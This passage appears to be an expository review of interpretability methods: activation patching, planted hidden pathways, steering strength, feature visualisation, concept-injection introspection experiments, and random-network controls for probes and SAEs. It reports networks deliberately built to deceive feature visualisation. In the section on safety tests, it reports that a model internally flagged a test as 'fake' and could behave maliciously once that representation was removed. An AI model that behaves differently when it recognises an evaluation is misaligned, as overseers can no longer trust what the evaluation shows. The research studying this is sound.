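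The patch changes the answer to class A in both cases. In case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state, so the patch works through a hidden pathway. This conclusion holds only for case 1, though Grant and colleagues draw it about the patch in general. In case 2 the score comes from unit 1, which class A uses, and the three hidden units take exactly the values they have for the first natural class-A state. The patched state in case 2 is still off-distribution, but the divergence disappears at the next layer.

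Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. If the answer then changes back, they take this to confirm that the patch relied on an unnatural state. Both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the score is 0, so the test rejects case 2 as well as case 1. The test goes wrong because a mixture of natural states need not behave like any of them. Here the mixture is the average of the two natural class-A states, and the network does not assign it to class A.

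A patch can also cause a dormant change, which has no effect where the researcher tests it but alters the output in another context. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a third class, C, and a number *k* that represents the context. Class A's score is now unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, class B's is always 0.25, and class C's is unit 3 plus *k* − 1. The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B.

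For case 1 after the patch, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores *k* − 0.5. The answer is A when *k* is at most 0.75. Above 0.75 the answer is C, although no natural state gives C unless *k* exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only with *k* at 0 would report a complete success. With *k* at 1, the patched network answers C, which neither natural class A nor natural class B would give.

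### Pathways planted on purpose

We can't check a method for detecting which successful patches depend on hidden pathways in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows which ones do. Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting the pathways. The September 2026 version of their study covers 1,405,500 interventions on four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

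The experiments used two tasks, each with only two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

A planted unit measures the state of a later layer along some direction and activates only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above the highest value that any prompt in the experiment produced, so the unit stays inactive on all these prompts and does not change the model's answers. If an intervention raises the later layer's value along that direction above the threshold, the unit activates and can shift the answer in either direction.

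Researchers built four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units, the second sends its signal into one existing neuron, and the third spreads its signal over 64 neurons. All three can cause unusual activity in single units. The fourth spreads its signal over 128 neurons and keeps each neuron's activity within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

To find out whether an intervention relied on a planted pathway, Liu and Chen ran it twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. Suppose the logit difference in favour of the predicted answer is 2 with the pathways on and −1 with them off. The intervention produced that answer only because of the pathways, so they label it a wrong-mechanism success. If the logit difference is still 0.8 with the pathways off, the intervention produces the answer without them, but Liu and Chen class it as pathway-dominated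 because the pathways supplied 1.2 of the 2, more than half. These labels are exact, but they cover only the planted pathways, and the model might already have had others.

### Looking for the pathway downstream

The obvious way to detect a hidden pathway is to measure how far the patched state is from natural ones. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural state. The local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states.

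Liu and Chen instead propose Hidden-Pathway Contribution, a test of the later layers. They first run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. They then repeat the intervention, but clamp every neuron that leaves its range to the edge of that range, one layer at a time. The score is the resulting drop in logit difference divided by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts. If clamping reduces the logit difference from 3 to 0.5, and the typical difference is 2, the score is 1.25.

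This test gives the right result in Grant and colleagues' small network. Unit 3 is always 0 in class A, so in case 1 the clamp sets it to 0 and the patch fails. In case 2, all the units are already within their class-A ranges, so the clamp changes nothing.

Liu and Chen compared the tests using AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A test below 0.5 tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

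| Test | Pathways visible in single units | Every unit within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later layers towards nearby natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

(Each range covers the average results for the four models and two tasks.)

The distances were worse than guessing on the gender task in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one. This partly reflects their design, because they chose how strongly the pathways respond. A natural hidden pathway might need a larger change, in which case distance would be more useful. Still, the result shows that a patched state can be close to natural ones and give the right answer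 through a pathway the network never uses.

Measuring how unusual the later layers are, without clamping, gave AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.94 for pathways visible in single units. Clamping does better because it tests whether the decision depends on the unusual activity. But high scores on these pathways are not very impressive, since they are exactly the kind the test is built to detect. When the pathway consists of new units, clamping them to 0 is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen assign the labels.

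The pathways that keep every neuron within its range are a harder test. On the three larger models, the basic version scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Moving the later layers towards nearby natural states raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task, the score reached only 0.48, and no test was reliably better than guessing. Liu and Chen consider such pathways an unsolved problem.

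Individual results were unstable. When one GPT-2 configuration was rerun on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one AUROC dropped from 0.72 to 0.51. The averages over many configurations are more trustworthy.

### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained planted pathways. On the gender task, with pathways visible in single units, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from the planted pathways, depending on the model. In GPT-2, DAS produced the predicted answer in roughly nine out of ten cases, and at least 90% of those successes came mainly from the planted pathway. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have reported an excellent match between the model and the hypothesis.

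This answers part of the earlier dispute. Wu and colleagues could dismiss the MLP result in GPT-2 because its accuracy was only 4%, but here the accuracy was high and the mechanism was still wrong.

DAS did not always use the shortcut. On the agreement task, at most about 7% of its successes in GPT-2 were pathway-dominated, perhaps because the natural signal there is strong, compared with between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, the pathways that kept every neuron within range accounted for no more than a quarter of successes in any model. DAS seems to find whichever route changes the output most easily, so the high percentages show what can happen when an easy shortcut exists, not how often real models have one.

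In another experiment, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. These were the 32 directions along which the patched layer's natural states vary most, plus the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, with the same visible pathways, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of these successes were pathway-dominated.

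### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen then applied their test to the original models, which had no exact labels. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if it scored above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical logit difference. For ordinary patching, average differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task.

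In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times when only the main direction of natural variation and the usual DAS direction were off limits. None of these successes was suspicious, even though restricted DAS was the more likely source of suspicious successes. The genuine signal is probably spread over many directions, so excluding a few leaves enough of it for DAS to use.

The result was different in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task were suspicious under the same restriction. All of them came from patches at the last token in layer 20. The neurons involved are active on ordinary prompts, but the patch had driven them outside their normal range. Patching the whole state at the same place produced no suspicious successes.

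Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Self-repair could also distort the score, since the clamp is itself an intervention and later layers may respond to it. The candidates are still a good reason to doubt any claim based on restricted DAS in that layer.

The low figures for the other interventions are harder to interpret. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways, where they knew the right answer. It caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that relied on pathways visible in single units, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on pathways within the natural range. The original models therefore probably make little use of pathways visible in single units in these experiments, but they could often use pathways within the natural range without the test detecting it.

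The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through the attention heads or another part of the sentence. "Natural" means natural for prompts built from a few templates, so a neuron that is silent on sentences about kings in Paris may be in regular use on other text.

### Two ways to keep interventions natural

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding a second goal, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS. They average natural states that already have the variable values the swap is supposed to create, then penalise DAS when the patched state is far from that average. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

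In an artificial task, a version of the loss that targets only the relevant directions reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training. Across these runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the directions transferred.

This loss reduces every kind of divergence, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, which were so rare in their language-model dataset that they had to generate more. The average can also be a poor target, since the average class-A state in their small network does not count as class A. Liu and Chen's results raise a further doubt, because interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were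 often closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen apply their own penalty to DAS when activations in the later layers move away from those of natural runs with the intended answer. In GPT-2, on the gender task with pathways visible in single units, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mainly through pathways the network never uses from nearly 100% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had found a route that the network does use and that worked almost as well.

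The reported tests of this penalty cover only GPT-2, and it works only if DAS can reach the genuine mechanism. When DAS was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal, the penalty reduced its successes, in one case from 66% of examples to 17%, but at least 92% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

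## What does forcing a feature on show about normal processing?

In activation patching, researchers insert a value that the network produced on another input. In steering, they choose the value themselves and can make it as large as they like. If adding a vector makes a model write about the sea, for example, that is good evidence that the vector's direction can control the output. It doesn't establish that the network represents the sea along that direction, or that it uses such a representation on ordinary inputs.

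### Control, representation and use

Suppose a direction seems to represent cheerfulness. To show that it controls how cheerful the text is, researchers must show that pushing along it changes the text as they predicted, and that comparable pushes in other directions don't have the same effect.

To show that a direction represents cheerfulness, researchers need recordings from the undisturbed model. The value along the direction should be higher when the model reads cheerful text than when it reads gloomy text on the same subject, including text that wasn't used to choose the direction.

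To show that a model uses a feature in normal processing, researchers need evidence that the feature's naturally occurring value affects the output. For example, they could lower the feature's value on cheerful text to the level typical of neutral text, and check whether the output becomes less cheerful by about the amount they predicted. Even this modest change can create an off-distribution state, and the divergence can be pernicious in Grant and colleagues' sense.

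In the three-unit network from the dispute over DAS, the dormant unit could control the output but did not represent the feature, while the disconnected unit represented the feature but could not control the output.

### How large is the push?

A common steering vector is the difference between two average states, like the one Grant and colleagues added in their small network. For cheerfulness, researchers would subtract the model's average state on gloomy prompts from its average state on cheerful ones. The vector also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets, such as the length of the prompts. Alternatively, researchers can use the direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned for a feature. They then add the vector at one layer while the model writes:

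new state = old state + *α* × *v*,

where *α* sets the strength. The later layers run as usual.

Suppose *v* has length 1, and the feature's value along it has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary inputs. Adding 30*v* raises an average value to 34, which is 15 standard deviations above the mean. If the values followed a bell curve, only about one in 3.5 million would be more than five standard deviations above the mean. Real features often produce more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, but 34 would probably still be far outside the range the later layers received in training.

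Forcing a feature on often takes a large push. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that a steering vector often needs to be at least about as long as the activation it modifies. In the larger of the paper's two Llama models, an activation contains 4,096 numbers, so its typical (root-mean-square) value along a random direction is its length divided by 64, the square root of 4,096. Adding a vector as long as the activation therefore changes the value along the vector's direction by 64 times that typical value. Activations probably vary more along a concept's direction than along a random one, so the push may be less extreme than this suggests, but it is still large.

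Adding a long steering vector also weakens the rest of the state, because transformer layers usually rescale the state to a standard size before using it. If the vector is as long as the state and at right angles to it, the combined state is √2 times as long as the original, and rescaling reduces the original contents to about 71% of their strength. If the vector is three times as long as the state, they fall to about 32%. Strong steering therefore acts partly like an ablation of everything the researcher did not mean to change.

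### Dose-response curves

Researchers can learn more by varying how strongly they force the feature on and plotting the effect, as pharmacologists do with the dose of a drug. Suppose *w* is the feature's value, with the mean and standard deviation above, and *u* is everything else that contributes to the output. In network A the output is *u* + 0.8*w*. In network B it is *u* + ReLU(*w* − 10), and *w* never exceeds 10 on ordinary inputs. The table shows how much each output rises when *w* is raised from a starting value of 4.

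| Amount added to *w* | In standard deviations | Rise in network A | Rise in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 15 | 24 | 24 |

The networks look identical at the largest dose, but the small doses show that only network A uses *w* on ordinary inputs, even if *w* tracks the concept perfectly in both networks.

A small push that has no effect is harder to interpret, because a network's output can stay the same across a range of neighbouring states and change sharply at the edge of that range. If a later layer responds only to whether *w* is above 5, raising *w* from 4 to 4.9 changes nothing, but raising it to 5.1 changes the output. The network uses *w*, because the natural values of *w* fall on both sides of 5. Researchers should therefore start from many natural values and push both up and down.

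Researchers also need to know whether any push of the same size would have worked. The usual control is a random vector of equal length. This is a rather weak test, because a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction that the later layers use. With 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about a sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction. Vectors for unrelated concepts are a stricter test, because they push the state in directions that the network probably uses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead uses a perturbation matched to the original in impact.

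### Images that excite a unit

Researchers had already met the problem of extreme activation in networks that classify images. In feature visualisation, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase one unit's activation. The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit detects. The method changes only the input, but the images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do.

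Supporters thought these synthetic images could isolate the cause of a unit's activity. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. An optimised image might contain only eyes. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether such images help people predict what a unit will do. They recruited 323 people online and used units from Inception-V1, a network that classifies photographs.

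In each trial, participants saw nine reference images for a unit and then two copies of a new photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right 67% of the time, whether the reference images were synthetic or were photographs that strongly activated the unit. Without reference images they scored 60%, while guessing would give 50%. Always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object would score 63%.

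Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better, scoring 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs, so carelessness does not explain the result. The squares had a fixed size and could not isolate every relevant detail, so synthetic images might help more in another task. But this test found no sign of the special causal insight that was supposed to justify using them.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, then showed that the images can be completely unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that made unit A copy unit F on photographs and unit D during feature visualisation. A simple version of such a circuit is

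A = ReLU(D − *k*(1 − E)) + ReLU(F − *k*E),

where E is 0 for photographs and 1 for synthetic images, and *k* is a large number. If D is 40, F is 3 and *k* is 100, A equals 3 for a photograph and 40 for a synthetic image. Anyone who optimises an image to excite A will therefore get an image that excites D, and the researchers could choose D to produce any pattern they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*. Their classifier for E was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

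In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly the same image without reducing the network's accuracy. This time, instead of using a classifier, they added parts that became active only when a unit's activation exceeded its natural range, which happens with synthetic images but not with photographs.

These networks were built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered ones. They compared how Inception-V1 processes photographs of a class, such as crocodiles, with how it processes the synthetic image for that class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for crocodile photographs were about as similar to those for the synthetic crocodile image as to those for photographs of unrelated things. Similarity to the synthetic image rose only in the last third.

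This suggests that a synthetic image often reaches the right output by a different route. It is weaker evidence that the image misrepresents the final unit, since early layers respond to colour and texture, and a drawing of a crocodile would probably also produce unusual activations there. Units that never activate on any image in the training set are more troubling. They made up between 2.28% and 4.36% of the units in three ResNets, although Inception-V1 had only 11. When Geirhos and colleagues visualised whole groups of such units, called silent channels, the images looked no different from those for active channels. An image can therefore suggest that a unit detects something even if the unit never activates on the training images.

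Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from extremes. Suppose someone knows only which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and that those activations are 1 and 0. If they guess 0.5 for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. The same applies to steering, because the response to an extreme value puts few limits on the response to ordinary values. Geirhos and colleagues do not consider feature visualisation a dead end, and suggest designing networks whose units are easier to predict.

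### Pulling steered states back

A different remedy is to keep the steering but correct the state it produces. Luo and colleagues trained a model of natural activations, using a billion states that two Llama models produced while reading web text. It is a diffusion model, the kind of model often used to generate images. In training, they mixed each natural state with random noise and taught the model to estimate what it would take to recover the original. The noisy state is

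*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tε*,

where *z*₀ is the natural state, *ε* is the noise and *t* sets the proportions.

To correct a steered state, researchers replace half of it with noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 small steps. The noise hides the unnatural details, and the diffusion model replaces them using what it has learned about natural states. If steering produced the pair (2, 0) in two activations that normally match, the correction would tend to move it towards (1, 1), which occurs naturally but no longer contains the exact value the researchers set.

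The diffusion model imitates natural states fairly well. For the smaller Llama, the statistical distance from real activations was 0.53 for the diffusion model's samples and 1.99 for states rewritten by a sparse autoencoder, while the distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22. For the larger Llama, the corresponding distances were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60, so the diffusion model's advantage over the autoencoder was smaller.

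Luo and colleagues then steered the larger model along 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder. Another language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the feature's description. At the same fluency, text from corrected steering matched the description better than text from steering alone. For a feature that was supposed to represent scientific testing methods, steering alone made the model repeat a phrase about "the determination of the method", while corrected steering produced a sentence about an association's official testing methods.

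The correction also improved the balance between fluency and the intended effect when Luo and colleagues steered towards positive sentiment or personality traits. It helped most with vectors longer than the average activation, where one would expect the worst damage. But fluency could still be low even with the correction. In one comparison of replies steered towards an "evil" persona, they matched the two methods at a fluency score of just 34 out of 100.

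If a vector works poorly by itself but better after correction, some of the original failure probably came from the unnatural state rather than a bad choice of direction. The correction therefore helps diagnose failed steering. It is weaker evidence about whether the network normally uses the direction, because the diffusion model treats each token separately and ignores the rest of the text, so a state that would be natural in a recipe could end up in a sentence about tax. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are another reason for caution, since an intervention can stay close to natural states and still succeed through the wrong mechanism.

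### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes steering experiments at Anthropic that tested whether models can report that someone has altered their internal state. Several groups have repeated or criticised these experiments.

To make a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average state for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" several times could infer from its own text that something is pushing it towards that concept.

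Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many, so this figure may be slightly too high. When nothing was injected, the publicly released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials, so their false-positive rate is unlikely to be above about 3%.

The dose mattered. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much stronger injections could make the replies incoherent. Lindsey used several controls to rule out simpler explanations:

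- The vectors might make the model say yes to anything. Injecting them during unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no" did not increase the number of "yes" answers.
- The vector might create an urge to mention the concept, with claiming to detect it as the easiest way to do so. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked. The model still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.
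- Any disturbance might be enough. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then they worked in only 9 of 100 trials.

The direction of an injected vector matters, but perhaps not because of its meaning. Lindsey injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. These have no obvious meaning, but at strength 4 they were about as effective as the originals. The model then named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no clear pattern. The model may respond to unusual activity along certain directions and guess what the activity represents.

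The result also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. The main experiment thus shows what the model can do when told about the intervention, which is weak evidence that it routinely monitors its own states.

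### Introspection or anomaly detection?

Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations differ from those expected in the context. Such a mechanism must have developed for another purpose, because nobody injected concepts during training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such anomaly detection is not introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent facts about its own representations.

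Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's main comparison, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added a condition that pushes the model towards a concept using only the prompt. Four open-weight models often labelled these trials as injections too, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models may be able to tell the difference.

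Passing this harder test would still not establish introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the state exceeds a certain length could detect many injections without representing anything about the state's content. Researchers would have to find the mechanism inside the model to rule out such rules.

Other replications suggest that detecting an injection and identifying its content are partly separate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

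In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into the open model Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials each. The model detected 38.2% of injections on average, but it detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. Even among the easiest concepts, it correctly named the concept in only 66.1% of the injections it detected.

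The easy concepts in Gemma included garlic and scorpions, and the impossible ones included irony and karma, but also pillows. But in Opus 4.1, Lindsey had the most success with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". If these reports came from a general ability to inspect internal states, we might expect the pattern to be more consistent across models. However, the models differ in many ways, and a vector can fail because it represents its concept badly.

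Some evidence counts against the idea that models merely notice odd words. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers asked three smaller models to locate injections. When the researchers injected nothing and instead replaced words in the text with the concept word or a random one, the models located the changes in only 0.87–11.13% of trials. This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' result, but the tasks differ. A model that fails to locate one strange word may still mistake a prompt full of hints for an injection.

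Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on ordinary processing. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and injected nothing. The model's state became more similar to the aquarium vector, and more so than when Lindsey told it *not* to think about aquariums. This supports the claim that the model represents the concept along that vector even without steering.

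In the other experiment, Lindsey placed an unrelated word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Models normally answered that it was an accident. They gave this answer less often after Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the states before the word, but injecting it after the word did not have a similar effect. The models therefore seem to use their earlier states when they answer such questions, which they can do without any injection. It is less clear that those states record an intention, because the injection may simply have made "bread" seem a more fitting reply.

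### Small pushes and swaps

A more recent study from Anthropic starts with small changes to ordinary states. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the state would affect the final state at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

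*J* = average of ∂(final state)/∂(state at the layer).

Combining *J* with the step that normally converts the model's final states into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing along the direction for "bread" would, on average, make the model more likely to write "bread" now or later. The calculation avoids the scale problem because it concerns tiny changes from natural states. But an average over many contexts may not describe what happens in any one of them.

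Gurnee and colleagues used these directions both to read undisturbed states and to change them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the directions for "halfway" and "done" were prominent, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. To test what these representations do, they swapped the state's values along two directions. If the values for "France" and "Spain" are 6 and 1, they become 1 and 6, and the part of the state at right angles to both directions stays the same. Because both values come from the same natural state, swapping them usually disturbs the state much less than adding a long vector, though the new combination may still be unnatural.

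Gurnee and colleagues conclude from these and other interventions that models have a small "workspace" of representations that they can report, control and reason with. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share a limited store of information. It is not very surprising that swapping values can change what a model says, since the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words. A swap that changed unspoken steps of reasoning in the predicted way would be more informative.

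The researchers also suppressed the whole workspace. They report that the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning. This fits their theory, but complex reasoning may just be easier to disrupt than the other abilities, as speech may be when the brain is injured. The result would be stronger evidence for the theory if removing a comparable amount of other information left reasoning intact.

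Their evidence from safety tests comes closer to showing that the model uses a representation in normal processing. In some of these tests, the model's states contained representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" before anyone intervened, as though it had recognised the test as artificial. Removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise would not, although the removal could also have disturbed later layers in other ways.

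Gurnee and colleagues also used training instead of steering, teaching a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and representations of words such as "honest" appeared in its states. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. Because the trained model produced them itself on new inputs, the researchers did not have to choose how strongly to activate them.

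## How much of what a probe or learned dictionary shows comes from the tool?

Researchers who patch or steer along a direction first have to find it, often with a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Another tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an input, such as pixels in a photograph, that matter most to the output. Like a biologist's stains, each of these tools makes some structure visible and may also add structure of its own. Researchers can check for this as Fischer did with peptone, by applying the tool to something that lacks the structure.

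### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analyzed the scans with methods common at the time, spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the photographs.

These methods divide the brain into thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and test each one separately. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the voxel's signal has nothing to do with the photographs. If researchers test 50,000 voxels and accept any with a p-value below 0.001, random noise alone will produce about 50 false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false positive below 5%, researchers would accept only voxels with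 a p-value below 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. The salmon's brain seemed to respond because the analysis included no such correction.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, reproduced the mistake in BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. They recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and found the directions along which each layer's activations varied most. Some of these directions correlated with whether a review was positive, at a p-value below 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for repeated tests, and expected the correlations to disappear if they did. But a probe on this untrained network also performed well above chance, and correcting for repeated tests does not solve that problem.

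One proposal is to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers would specify which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. They would then report the uncertainty and compare the explanation with explicit alternatives.

More data will not always help, because several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a network outputs max(*a*, *b*), where components *a* and *b* each copy an input of 0 or 1. A circuit containing either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if the researcher sets *a* to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which the circuit with only *b* fails to predict. Setting *b* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *a* in the same way, which leaves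 the circuit with both. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

### Random weights and random labels

The most obvious control for a trained network is the same network with random weights. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this control on saliency maps in 2018. Many saliency methods rely on the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. A map for a photograph of a cat might highlight the ears, which suggests that the network recognises cats by their ears.

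Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the network's weights and made the maps again. They also trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels, so that ears no longer reliably predicted the label "cat". In both tests, many of the methods produced maps nearly identical to the originals. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness and has no information about the network.

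Leavitt and Morcos explain that gradient methods naturally emphasise edges, which people also find striking. The maps from these methods therefore looked sensible regardless of what the network had learned. In one study the maps did not help people predict a network's answers, and in another they helped only a little.

Probes have a different weakness, because a probe is itself a trained model and can learn the task on its own. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the label from the network's activations. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised which label went with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on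 the control task.

Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 96% accuracy and scores 90% on the control task, while a smaller probe scores 94% and 70%. The smaller probe's success is better evidence about the network because its selectivity, the difference between its two scores, is 24 points instead of 6. A selective probe can still detect a property that the network never uses, because the control task only measures how easily the probe memorises.

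### One probe and 200 random networks

Random networks also make it possible to calculate a p-value. Suppose a probe reads a network's activations on 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and classifies 72% correctly. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is nearly 14 standard deviations above chance. The researcher then gives the network new random weights 200 times and trains a fresh probe each time. Of these 200 probes, 11 score at least 72%. Méloux and colleagues recommend the formula

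p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks),

which gives 12/201, or about 0.06. The extra 1s count the trained network as one of the group. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, and it would come in the top 12 with a probability of 12/201.

A result that looked overwhelming against guessing thus narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The network may still have learned something about sentiment, and the p-value is not the probability that it learned nothing. The trained network's lead is also much smaller if the random networks average 66%, at 6 points compared with 22 points over chance.

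The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 20, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to pass at the 0.05 level. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, in each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues tested BERT's layers on sentiment and compared them with 20 random versions of the network. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random versions. This is weak evidence that the layers had learned nothing about sentiment, because one high-scoring random network was enough to make a layer fail, and the trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers. The middle layers passed when the task was to identify parts of speech,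 so the test can detect real learning, although the effects were much smaller than they had looked against the usual baseline.

### SAEs trained on random networks

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores one direction for each feature. It approximates an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …,

where each *d* is a feature's direction and each *z* is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers often judge an SAE by whether people or language models can describe what activates its features.

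Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether such descriptions depend on training in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. For some of these, they drew new weights at random but kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. One of those versions also kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. A separate version used the model's weights from before training.

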